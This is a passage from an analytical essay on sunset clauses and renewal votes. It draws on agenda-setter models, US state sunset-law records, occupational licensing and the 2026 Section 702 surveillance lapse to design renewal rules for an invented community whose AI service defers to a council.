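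Given enough rounds, the setter can always do this if, for every option except its favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition typically fails for a single issue on one scale, such as the deference number. In the example above, no majority would raise deference once it had reached 50, however many rounds the council had. But in the standard model of voting on several issues, the condition almost always holds when there are at least three issues. It also holds whenever the setter can offer side payments.

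If the council bundled the three subjects in its record (mourning, burial plots and the kitchen) into one proposal and kept revising it during the last weeks of the term, it might do much better than it does in the table. The end date would also help the council. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with earlier models in which the group can reconsider without limit and the setter has far less power. A community could avoid most of this by voting on each subject separately and letting members put their own proposals on the ballot.

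### Evidence from school budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school budget votes closely matched the model. The state let each school district raise a limited amount without asking voters, based on the district's finances in 1916 plus 6% a year. For many districts that amount was zero. Anything more required approval in a referendum, and school officials wrote the proposal. If voters got what the median voter wanted, a figure from 1916 should have made no difference to spending in the 1970s.

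Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Officials proposed budgets 14.3% higher where the fallback was just below that level than where it was just above it, after allowing for differences in income, tax cost and the number of students per family. The estimated effect is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers had to estimate the threshold from the same data, and the sample was small.

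Voters' beliefs about the fallback also mattered. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, which should have put nearly all of them above the threshold. Voters behaved as if this aid did not exist, so the fallback seemed worse to them than it was. The notice sent to all 1,000 adults before the renewal vote should therefore describe exactly what the service will do after a lapse. Otherwise, the council's supporters can let people believe that nobody will be able to book a burial.

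Officials usually did not cut a budget by much after voters rejected it. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. After the 42 first defeats, officials resubmitted 16 budgets unchanged, slightly increased three and cut only ten by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout rose at later votes, and that some opponents may have changed their minds as school closures drew nearer. Some Oregon districts that failed to pass a budget did close their schools for several months.

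A later change in the law is a better test because it altered the fallback within the same state. From 1987 to 1990, a district that rejected a budget kept at least the previous year's spending, before any adjustment for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this greatly reduced officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

The effect may be weaker in a small community. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that between 1981 and 1986 large Oregon districts used low fallback budgets to get more money than the median voter wanted. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) also found, across 544 districts in New York State, that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Councillors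 who meet their voters at the communal kitchen every day would presumably find it harder to threaten them. An AI's silence about mourning is also a much milder threat than a closed school, although losing the booking system would be more serious.

### Lapses that change nothing

A milder fallback weakens the council's threat, but a fallback can be too mild. The largest example is in the US Congress. A law may authorise funding for a programme until a set date, while separate appropriations, usually annual, supply the money. After that date, the rules of either chamber may prevent members from considering an appropriation for the programme, but Congress has often suspended or waived those rules.

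The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. It linked 512 of them to 2026 appropriations totalling $494 billion. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, an earlier edition counted 1,118 expired authorizations, about 44% of which had been out of date for more than ten years.

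These programmes may still be legal, because what expired was Congress's guidance on how much to spend, and the law that created the programme may still be in force. Congress also makes a new decision to fund them with each appropriation. But the expiry date has little effect, because the legislators who would have to enforce the rule can set it aside. *Lasting Legislation*, a law review article, argues that this is typical of temporary laws. Legislators get around the limits when there is political pressure to do so, and the public still has to bear the disruption to its plans. Similarly, surveillance continued after Section 702, its basis in US law, had lapsed.

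In the invented community, the operator would be in Congress's position. It could keep passing the council's rulings to the model "for the time being" after 1 March, and most people would welcome that.

Texas came closer to a real lapse in 2019. The state's Sunset Advisory Commission had reviewed the board that licenses plumbers, found that getting a licence could take up to eight months, and recommended moving the work to a larger department. The House wanted to delay the move until 2021, but a committee of both chambers removed the delay, and representatives then had to accept or reject the final bill. The commission's vice chair, Chris Paddie, told them that a separate "safety net" bill would keep the board going if this one failed. They rejected the final bill by 88 votes to 57, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (2019).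 Three hours later, Paddie corrected himself, saying there was no safety net and rejection would abolish both the board and the state's plumbing law. The House voted again and rejected the bill by 78 to 68.

This fits the agenda-setter model only in part. When representatives learned that the fallback was much harsher than they had thought, support for the bill rose from 57 to 68, as the model predicts. But a majority still turned down an offer that looks far better than having no plumbing law. Some may have expected a rescue, and others were angry with the Senate for overriding the House, neither of which the model includes.

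If they did expect a rescue, they were right. The board and the law were due to expire on 1 September, but on 13 June Governor Greg Abbott suspended the expiry until 31 May 2021. He used disaster powers connected with Hurricane Harvey, which had struck almost two years earlier, and argued that rebuilding required licensed plumbers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Keep Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners Active* (2019). LegiScan's *TX HB636* (2021) shows that a bill to continue the board took effect on 26 May 2021, five days before the suspension ran out. The board's next review is due in 2032–33, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners*.

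The board never closed, although renewal had failed twice in one evening. The governor prevented the lapse because its effects would have been so severe. An operator would face the same pressure if the service stopped handling burials, and could easily restore the council's authority over everything to solve one family's problem. The community could prepare by writing a narrow emergency rule into the record. For example, the rule might let the operator apply the council's last ruling to a single named case, with a public notice, but not extend the term.

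### Making a lapse real without cutting people off

The bookings and rotas keep running after a lapse, so the service only has to stop treating the council's view as decisive. How quickly it can do that depends on the subject.

Mourning needs almost no transition. From 1 March the service can describe both customs, ask each household which it follows, and adjust the rota. Burial plots are harder. The service could keep booking any plot that only one family wants, and send disputes to the tellers for 90 days while the members choose someone else to settle them. The kitchen can serve only one main menu on a fast day, so the last menu rule could stay in force until a set date, by which the members would have to adopt or replace it.

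A simpler plan would be to withdraw deference on all subjects at the same rate. The agenda-setter model gives a rough test. Suppose that after a lost vote, deference stays at 60 for six months, then drops to 40, 20 and 0 for six months each, which covers the two years a renewal would have lasted. Suppose also that members judge the schedule by its average distance from what they want. The median member wants 50, so her distances are 10, 10, 30 and 50, an average of 25, and the council can get her to accept 75. That is better for her than the 100 she would accept if deference dropped to 0 immediately, but worse than the 60 she would have had without a sunset clause.

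The level at which the withdrawal stops makes more difference than its speed:

| Deference in each six months after a lapse | Average distance from 50 | Most the council can get by proposing renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 60, 40, 20, 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 60, 40, 40, 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 60, 50, 50, 50 | 2.5 | 52.5 |

These figures assume a single vote. A council that lost could ask again during the withdrawal, as Oregon's school officials did. Once deference had dropped to 20, members would compare any new proposal with 20 or less, so the council could get at least 80. The further deference falls below 50, the more the council can get, so a patient council might gain by losing the first vote. Stopping the withdrawal near 50 prevents this, as does letting members amend any second proposal.

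A real community can't look up the value that corresponds to 50 in the model, so the members have to approximate it by choosing the fallback themselves, in an open vote on each subject, well before the renewal campaign begins. If the council is the only proposer, this vote matters more than the renewal vote, because the fallback largely determines what renewal will look like. The council should not word the question. Its offer to accept a fallback of zero would appear modest, but in the model zero is the fallback that helps the council most.

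A gradual withdrawal also leaves some authority with people who have just lost a vote. Texas's general rule for abolished agencies, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, lets an agency continue for a year to conclude its business, with its full powers unless the law provides otherwise. This is closer to a postponement than to a withdrawal. It may suit an agency with contracts to finish, but there is no similar reason to keep a widow off the rota for forty days when her family's custom is seven. The community would do better to set a separate timetable for each subject and let changes that need no preparation take effect on the first day.

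The service could then publish a monthly count of what households chose. If it offered both customs, and 30 of the first 200 bereaved households chose seven days, the members would have evidence the old rotas could not provide. If every household chose forty days, the council would have a much better argument for getting its authority back. A tester should first check that the service had offered the choice.

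## Why renewals usually pass, and what a pass shows

Most communities would seldom need the fallback, because renewals usually pass. In the invented community, 410 of the 640 members who voted chose to keep the council. They may have been content with it, but they may also have voted out of habit, heard mainly from the councillors' relatives, or worried about losing the rotas. American state legislatures have decided more than 2,000 renewals since 1976, and their record gives some idea of how much a yes vote shows.

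### The record of state sunset laws

Thirty-six states adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1982, according to Kearney's survey of them in *Sunset* (1990). By January 1989 the laws had ended about 325 public bodies, and 12 of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their laws, according to Kearney's findings as reported in Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994). In a 2001 survey cited in the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006), 32 of the 45 states that replied had tried sunset reviews, and 16 of those had given them up. South Carolina did so in 1998, after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained by ending programmes.

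Some of the states that dropped out had ended many agencies, including 50 in Illinois and 28 in Arkansas. According to Daniels, Kearney's explanation is that nearly all of these states had weak legislatures, where part-time members with few professional staff could not keep up with the work.

Three sources show what happened to the bodies under review. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens 1982), a survey for the campaign group Common Cause, covers every state that then had a sunset law. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015) has results from 11 states. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives totals for Texas since 1977.

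| Source | Reviews covered | Number | Bodies ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens | 35 states, 1976–81 | nearly 1,500 | almost 20% |
| Baugus and Bose | 11 states, 2005–14 | 505 | 21% |
| Baugus and Bose | the same, without Ohio | 231 | 11% |
| Sunset Advisory Commission | Texas, since 1977 | 603 | 7%, plus 9% whose work moved elsewhere |

These shares make the reviews look tougher than they were, because many of the bodies were already defunct or very small. When Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review in 1980, only one was still functioning. Ohio reviewed an unusual number of minor boards and temporary committees, so Baugus and Bose also give a figure that excludes Ohio. In four of their 11 states, 48 reviews led to no terminations.

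Abolishing a body can also leave most of its work in place. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) covers 12 Texas bodies, only three of which faced abolition. Legislators abolished one of the three, the Texas Lottery Commission, and gave the lottery to another department with some new restrictions. In the invented community, the equivalent would be a new council that took over the old one's forty-day rule.

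But renewal often brought changes. Stephens found that legislatures modified about a third of the bodies they reviewed, or almost half excluding one state that renewed very large numbers without change. In Baugus and Bose's small, unscientific sample, seven of 12 renewals came with significant changes. They think such changes are the main purpose of sunset laws. A legislature can rarely threaten to cut off a whole department's money over one small agency, but an end date lets it threaten the agency alone, which gives the agency a reason to bargain.

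Most of the evidence for such improvements comes from people with a stake in the process. Common Cause had campaigned for sunset laws since 1976, and the officials who answered its questionnaire ran the reviews. But a count of abolished agencies leaves out improvements, so a low count does not prove the reviews were useless.

### Licensing boards

Occupational licensing boards are probably the closest match for the council. A barbers' board decides who may cut hair, much as the council decides who may have a burial plot, and the board's rules often favor barbers who are already licensed.

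*The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. Courts ended licensing in two of them. Two more followed sunset reviews in Colorado, which stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981 and egg candlers, who check eggs by holding them up to a light, in 1994. Some of the occupations had few members left to object. Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers, and Virginia had four licensed naturopaths.

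Reviewers sometimes recommended ending a licence, but legislators took no action. Even a repeal might not last. The Cato Institute notes that campaigns to bring back the licence soon followed in four of the eight cases. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013.

More recent figures are less bleak. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, the Texas sunset process removed 68 types of licences, registrations and permits, including licences for guard-dog trainers and cemetery brokers. More than 100,000 people and businesses had held the ones it removed. But Rhode Island cut 27 licences through its 2016 budget while its sunset programme was inactive, according to the John Locke Foundation's *The ice jam of occupational licensing is still breaking* (2017). A determined legislature can evidently remove licences that have no end date.

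An end date may still help. Sobel and Dove (2016), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, compared review rules across all 50 states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective at reducing regulation. Such comparisons are difficult partly because states that want less regulation may also be more likely to adopt sunset provisions.

### A very large estimated benefit

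In *An Iridescent Sunset*, Jones and Quandt (2025) estimated a much larger effect than this record suggests. They used difference-in-differences on state data from 1963 to 2022, comparing income changes in states that adopted a sunset law with changes over the same years in states that had not. For some states they also built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble the adopter before its law began.

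Ryan Quandt reports in a summary for the Archbridge Institute that adoption was associated with a rise in real GDP per head of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The gains tapered off after about five years. When the researchers excluded states without a good match, the average effect was meaningfully smaller, and the estimates for some groups of adopters were small or negative.

The headline figure, a 27% gain over ten years, is hard to believe. It means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year from laws that mostly had legislators review small regulatory boards. Baugus and Bose cite a dissertation by Jonathan Waller that found no significant difference in government spending between states with and without sunset laws.

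The timing of adoption is another problem. Alaska adopted its law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska pipeline. Florida, Texas and Arizona also adopted early, while Michigan, New York and Massachusetts did not, and the economies of these states differed in many ways. Matching is supposed to correct for such differences. The estimate shrinks when the matching is stricter, which suggests that these differences account for part of the estimate.

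Quandt is also chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for changes in state policy. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the data and code are public, so other economists can test the result.

The pattern over time is more believable than the size of the gain. Jones and Quandt think the first reviews cleared out a backlog of low-value agencies, and the survivors then learned how to pass. Daniels's counts fit this. Sunset laws ended 271 bodies in roughly their first six years and only about 54 more by January 1989. Old grievances, such as the lost seven-day custom, would similarly be most likely to come up at the council's first renewal vote. By the fifth vote, the council would know what to promise and whom to visit.

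### Why bodies survive review

Underhill and Ayres (2022) point out in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that people who benefit from a law, or come to rely on it, are likely to join the effort to renew it. Renewal can therefore get easier with each term even if the law works no better.

Legislators may be unable to let a body expire when everyone relies on it. In 2009 the Texas legislature failed to pass the sunset bill for the state's transport department and then had to hold a special session to keep the department going, according to the Texas Comptroller. The community avoids the worst of this problem by keeping the bookings and rotas outside the vote, but not all of it, because families will have planned around the council's rulings.

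The beneficiaries also make up much of the audience at hearings. In 70% of the states that Stephens surveyed, the average public hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of respondents heard only from licensed professionals. In North Carolina, lawyers and doctors objected to the state sunset commission's recommendations for the boards that oversee them. The legislature took away the commission's staff in 1981 and repealed automatic termination. In 1979, Texas legislators adopted the smallest share of their sunset commission's recommendations in law and real estate, the two fields that had given them the most campaign money. Two cases are too few to prove that the money was the cause.

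*Agency Heads Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas USA* (1997) similarly suggests that agencies with more influence and constituent support can easily resist change. In the invented community, the nine councillors and their families would attend every meeting. The 120 adults from seven-day families also have a strong interest, but they can act on it only if they know what they have lost and can find one another.

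Reviewers often lacked the information to make a good case against renewal. Almost half of the states told Stephens that they had no adequate measure of how well agencies performed or whether they were worth having. In seven states, the agency under review played a major part in writing its own evaluation. An AI service could give reviewers better information, since it can count the requests it turned down. But its rotas would make the council's rule look universally popular, as explained earlier.

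Sunset reviews were also limited by time, and the most common complaint was that they took too much of it. Alabama's House of Representatives voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours in 1977, or less than a minute each, and did the same the following year. Tennessee set its priorities more carefully, with 6,000 hours for its mental health department and fewer than 50 for four agricultural boards. A community with one council and one AI service would not have Alabama's problem, but it might if every school, clinic and shop had its own AI with its own list of authorities to renew.

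Legislators also have more to fear from a lapse than from a poor renewal. If they abolish a board and somebody gets hurt, voters know whom to blame, while an unnecessary board costs each customer only a little. The fear is greatest in national security. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, strongly favours end dates, but warns that even a temporary lapse in a critical surveillance power could be very serious. Members who vote by secret ballot are less exposed to blame than legislators, but the service's operator is more exposed and may quietly encourage a yes vote.

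### Renewing without updating

Legislators can also review a law at length and still leave its most outdated part unchanged. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Its formula covered places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and had low voter registration or turnout in the 1964 presidential election. Congress later added data from 1968 and 1972.

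The approval requirement was temporary, and Congress renewed it several times. In 2006, after long hearings, Congress renewed it for another 25 years, by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. The House rejected an amendment that would have updated the formula for selecting places, so the law continued to select them by what had happened there more than 30 years earlier.

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, mainly because the majority thought it no longer reflected current conditions. The approval requirement remained in the statute but applied almost nowhere. The dissenting justices thought the formula still identified the places with the worst problems and that Congress had gathered ample evidence of this. The near-unanimous vote to renew the law could not settle whether the formula was still reasonable,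 because legislators could support the law's purpose without having any view on the formula. Many also had a reason not to reopen it, since a new formula might have added their own states.

Entries in the community's record could go out of date in the same way. Suppose that in 2037 the tellers still use the 2027 membership roll, and 200 adults have moved in since then. An overwhelming vote to renew the council would not show that the newcomers supported it. The tellers should therefore have to confirm or amend every entry in the record at each renewal, including who may vote and which subjects the council decides.

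### Whether an end date makes people agree too easily

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that a sunset clause with weak reviews can be harmful as well as useless, because it helps to entrench the mistake it was meant to correct. Legislators who are uneasy about a new security power insist on an end date, which makes the power easier to pass. When the date arrives, there is no serious reassessment. Conditions have not changed as people expected, and the president has an outsized influence on counterterrorism policy.

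Lauenroth replies that this confuses correlation with cause. Congress overreacts after an attack whether or not it adds an end date, and its 2001 and 2002 authorisations for military force were both permanent and badly flawed. He also thinks renewals can correct a law, and cites the privacy protections Congress added when it renewed Section 702.

His best example is about which side has to win a vote. In 2021 the House voted by 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 Iraq authorisation, but the Senate did not follow, so it stayed in force. If it had been due to expire that year, the same House majority could have ended it by voting against renewal, without any action by the Senate or the president.

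The permanent authorisations show that Congress can overreach without a sunset clause, but a sunset clause may still win over some doubtful legislators. Underhill and Ayres cite Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel's study of 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress, in which 13% of bills with a time limit passed, compared with 5% of permanent ones. The two groups of bills may have differed in other ways, so Underhill and Ayres ran an experiment.

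In one experiment, 1,639 US adults each read about a randomly assigned proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or politically neutral. It either had no end date, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless a government department certified that it had worked.

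Neither kind of end date raised support overall. Liberals became more willing to support conservative laws, but conservatives did not become more willing to support liberal ones. Participants also thought Congress would be less likely to keep a failed law if it had an end date. If Berman is right about renewals, that confidence is misplaced.

The experiment therefore only partly supports Berman's first step, that end dates make people agree more easily. The sample came from an online marketplace for paid tasks. It was large enough to test the overall effect but not designed to test liberals and conservatives separately, and the researchers did not expect the difference they found between them. Legislators may also react differently from the public.

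The same thing could happen when a community first considers deferring to a council. The 120 might accept the council's authority over mourning because it would last only two years. If later renewals were nearly automatic, they would have dropped their opposition in return for very little. They would do better to settle the fallback and the right to propose amendments before agreeing to the first term.

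### How much to infer from a pass

A short calculation shows why a yes vote may be weak evidence. Let b be the chance, before the vote, that the council still has the community's backing. Let s be the chance that renewal passes if it does, and t the chance that renewal passes if it does not. After a pass:

chance that the council has backing = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × t)

Suppose the odds are even beforehand, so b is 50%, and that a council with backing wins 98% of the time. The result then depends on t:

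| Chance of a pass without backing | Chance of backing after a pass | Chance of backing after a defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 17% |
| 30% | 77% | 3% |

In the first row, the vote should hardly change anyone's beliefs, because the council would probably have won with or without the community's backing. In the second row, the same result is decent evidence that the council has that backing. In the earlier model of how long a term should last, p was the chance that a review detects a loss of backing, which equals 1 − t. The first row corresponds to that model's weak reviews, where p is 0.1.

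Several passes in a row are only modest evidence of backing. If t is 90%, three passes raise the chance of backing to 56%, and ten raise it to 70%. These figures assume that each vote is an independent test. If members renew out of habit, or hear only from the council's friends, the next vote will probably go the same way, and later passes add almost no evidence.

A high renewal rate across many bodies is equally ambiguous. Suppose that 90% of renewals pass, close to the rate Baugus and Bose found outside Ohio, and that bodies with backing again win 98% of the time. All of these cases would produce the same 90%:

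| Share of bodies with backing | Chance of a pass without backing | Share of renewed bodies with backing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 98% |
| 50% | 82% | 54% |
| 10% | 89% | 11% |

The first row describes a system that works well and mostly reviews popular bodies, while the last describes rubber-stamping. The renewal rate alone is not enough to tell them apart, so critics who treat a high rate as proof of failure and officials who treat it as proof of approval are both mistaken.

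### Telling satisfaction from rubber-stamping

Amendments are the easiest sign to look for. If members renew the council but take mourning off its list, they must have thought about what they were voting on. An amendment is weaker evidence if the council chose it, because a council that is sure to win might give up the fast-day menu to look responsive while keeping everything that matters to it.

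An approaching vote can prompt changes that the result doesn't show. A third of the states told Stephens that agencies had fixed problems before a review. If the council allowed seven-day mourning in the autumn of 2028 and then won easily in January, the end date would have helped it win by prompting that change. The tellers could check for this by comparing rulings from the last six months of the term with those from the middle.

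A yes vote is more informative when the ballot names an alternative. If members can vote only on whether to renew the council, they have to guess what would happen otherwise. A better ballot would include a specific alternative, such as letting each family follow its own mourning custom while the council keeps control of burial plots. Texas legislators usually get something similar, because the Sunset Advisory Commission sends them detailed recommendations. Since 2001, 80% of these have become law.

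The community could also have an outsider write an assessment before the campaign begins. If councils with bad assessments win as often as councils with good ones, either the voters know something the assessor missed or they are not responding to evidence. Stephens found that state legislatures differed in how often they followed reviewers' recommendations. In about six states out of ten, legislators accepted more than three-quarters of them. Officials who answered the questionnaire said that pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected recommendations.

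The clearest sign that a pass means something is that renewals sometimes fail. Baugus and Bose mention that Texas let its dental licensing board expire when the board would not agree to a compromise legislators wanted, which gave other boards reason to take the threat seriously. A single community votes too rarely to learn much this way, since a council that deserved to win could go 20 years without a defeat. Voting separately on mourning, burial plots and the kitchen would give the community three results each time, and the council could lose authority over one without losing the others.

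The operator could also publish the renewal results from other places that use the same service. If 200 councils came up for renewal and none lost a subject, it would be hard to believe that all 200 still had their communities' support. Members should then give their own council's renewal little weight.

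## How incumbents can control their own renewal

A council can improve its chances of renewal without becoming more popular. It might choose a convenient date for the vote, word the question itself, attach something members want to the renewal, withhold awkward evidence or decide how to count the votes. Under some rules it could renew itself. The 2026 fight in the US Congress over renewing Section 702, a surveillance power, involved several of these methods, but the power still lapsed.

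### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US agencies collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Congress created the power in 2008 with an end date. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also pick up messages from Americans in touch with a target, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. The main dispute at recent renewals has been whether these searches should need one.

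The 2024 renewal of Section 702 ran until 20 April 2026. Trump had written "KILL FISA" in 2024, but once back in office he asked for an 18-month renewal with no changes, according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026). In the early hours of 17 April, House leaders first tried to pass a five-year renewal with limited reforms, but more than a dozen Republicans blocked it. About 20 Republicans then joined most Democrats to defeat the president's version. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House passed a ten-day extension instead, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

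On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. To win over reluctant Republicans, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had repeatedly said the Senate would not accept the ban, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Congress then moved the end date again, to 12 June.

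By June Democrats had a new objection to extending the Section 702 surveillance power: Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, his housing chief, as acting director of national intelligence, and Pulte might oversee it. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voting against it. The power lapsed the next night, for the first time since 2008. Two days later Trump announced that he opposed any renewal without the Save America Act, a voter-identification bill, as Roy reported in *Trump ties spy powers extension to controversial voter ID bill*.

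Collection continued after the lapse because the law's transition rules keep existing orders in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In March the secret court that supervises the programme had approved another year, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that legislators had turned to other business. One Republican described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

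Renewal became urgent again when the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. They take over in January, and supporters of the power in both parties want to renew it before then, possibly inside the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* that on 3 December Thune took the first procedural step towards a large bill that would fund the government after 11 December and might include the defence bill. Thune had not yet released the text. As of 4 December Congress had not renewed the power, and it was unclear whether the defence bill would do so.

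The supporters have substantial reasons. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), officials say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme, and that delay endangers troops abroad and people at home. They also argue that a warrant requirement would slow investigations of terrorism and espionage. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, told The Washington Times (2026) that phone and internet companies would stop providing data without the law's protection from lawsuits. Jim Himes, Warner's counterpart in the House, thought relying on the court's approval was risky because nobody had tested that theory in court.

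The risk before March looks smaller than they suggested. According to the Congressional Research Service, the protection from lawsuits still covers existing orders, and the court can hold a company in contempt if it refuses to obey one. In 2008 the same court ruled that it could still enforce orders issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired. But after 17 March the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, which would make the programme much smaller.

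The community's transition rule would be much narrower, covering only households already in mourning when the council's authority ends. Defense One (2026) reported that nobody was sure whether agencies could add new targets after the lapse. The community should decide beforehand whether the council can take new cases after its authority ends, because if it could keep ruling on them for nine months, neither side would have much reason to hurry.

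### Setting the date

Changing the date of a renewal can change who votes on it. Himes said "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits until early 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The attorney general, the intelligence director and the head of the CIA have jointly asked Congress to act now. The likely reason, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), is that a Democratic Congress would probably add stronger warrant requirements.

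The critics want to wait for the same reason. Senator Ron Wyden, who has spent years trying to limit such searches, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The present Congress is entitled to vote until January, but either date favors one side. The problem is that people who already know how each Congress is likely to vote can still choose which one decides.

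Officials can also avoid a vote by never scheduling it. Fourteen US state constitutions require a regular vote on whether to call a convention to revise the constitution. This requirement is meant to let voters bypass legislators, who may not want a convention that could reduce their powers. Oklahoma's constitution requires the vote at least once every 20 years. The state held one in 1970, but the legislature did not put the question on the ballot in 1990 or 2010.

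A fixed calendar failed in Oklahoma because a convention could not happen unless the legislature scheduled a vote, and the legislature lost nothing by not scheduling one. A sunset clause reverses this incentive because the council loses the AI's deference if nobody organises the vote.

The council might still want to hold the vote early. Suppose 80 adults who work away from the village come home each December, and most of them dislike the council. A vote in October would leave them out. The record should therefore set a short window, such as the second half of January, for every renewal. A petition could force an earlier vote, but the council should not be able to call one.

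### Wording the question

In April 2026, House leaders used a procedural rule to block a separate vote on requiring warrants. Two years earlier, a similar amendment had failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Many members might have preferred a renewal that required warrants to either version on offer, but they could not vote for one.

The leaders controlled the wording but still did not get a long renewal that night. In the agenda-setter model, such control works best when voters fear the fallback, but most members of Congress knew or at least suspected that collection would continue for months after a lapse. That made the leaders' proposals easier to reject, although party loyalty and the dispute over Pulte also affected the later votes.

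A few words in a ballot question might change the result. In 1970, Alaska's ballot used the phrase "As required by the Constitution" to introduce the question of whether to hold a constitutional convention. Voters approved a convention by fewer than 500 votes out of about 69,000. In *Boucher v. Bomhoff* (1972), the state's supreme court found the phrase misleading because voters could have thought the constitution required a convention, when it required only that the question be asked. The state asked again in 1972 in plain words, and voters rejected a convention by nearly two to one. The wording may not explain the whole change, since two years had passed and more people voted.

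The court's safeguard worked in Alaska, but it took two years, which is a full term in the invented community. It would be quicker to agree on the wording before anyone knows who will benefit. The record could contain a standard question: "Should the service keep following the council on mourning until 1 March 2031? If not, it will describe both customs and let each household choose." The tellers would change only the subject, the date and the description of the fallback. Members who wanted another option could add it with, say, 50 signatures.

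### Bundling the question with other matters

In 2026, politicians tried to tie the renewal of Section 702 to a currency ban, an elections bill and the defence bill. The currency ban may have helped the renewal bill through the House but made it harder to pass in the Senate. Trump's demand for the elections bill gave Democrats another reason to refuse renewal. The defence bill is a more powerful vehicle because most legislators want to pass it anyway.

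Some supporters say they lack time for a separate bill. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the Senate did not have two weeks to spend on surveillance alone, as Macon (2026) reported in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*. Warner thinks the renewal can pass this year only if it is attached to something else. But 27 civil society groups have asked Congress to keep it out of the defence bill and any other must-pass bill, and to debate it properly. Reform groups object that legislators would have to accept warrantless searches or vote against the whole defence bill.

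Bundling even one other question into the renewal vote could save the council's authority. Suppose 350 of 640 voters want to end its authority over mourning and 290 want to keep it. The council would lose by 60 votes. If a single vote decided both that authority and the online rotas, and 40 of the council's opponents cared more about keeping the rotas, the council would win by 330 to 310.

Most US state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, a safeguard that Congress lacks. Many states apply a similar rule to citizens' ballot measures. Deciding what counts as one subject is difficult. In *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), Matsusaka and Hasen found that state judges were more likely to uphold a ballot measure if they probably agreed with its politics. The difference was larger in states whose courts enforced the rule strictly. A single-subject rule can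 therefore give a good deal of power to whoever interprets it.

The community can avoid most of that problem by voting separately on each subject in its record, so the tellers do not have to decide what belongs together. The council could still announce a popular new burial ground the week before the vote. No ballot rule would prevent that, and opening the burial ground may even be a good decision.

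### Holding the evidence

The court approved another year of surveillance on 17 March 2026, but reportedly criticised how the agencies were searching the data. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the agencies had used filtering tools to narrow broad results to particular people, including Americans, without logging this as a search. The government has not published the ruling. Macon gives 13 September as the legal deadline for declassifying it.

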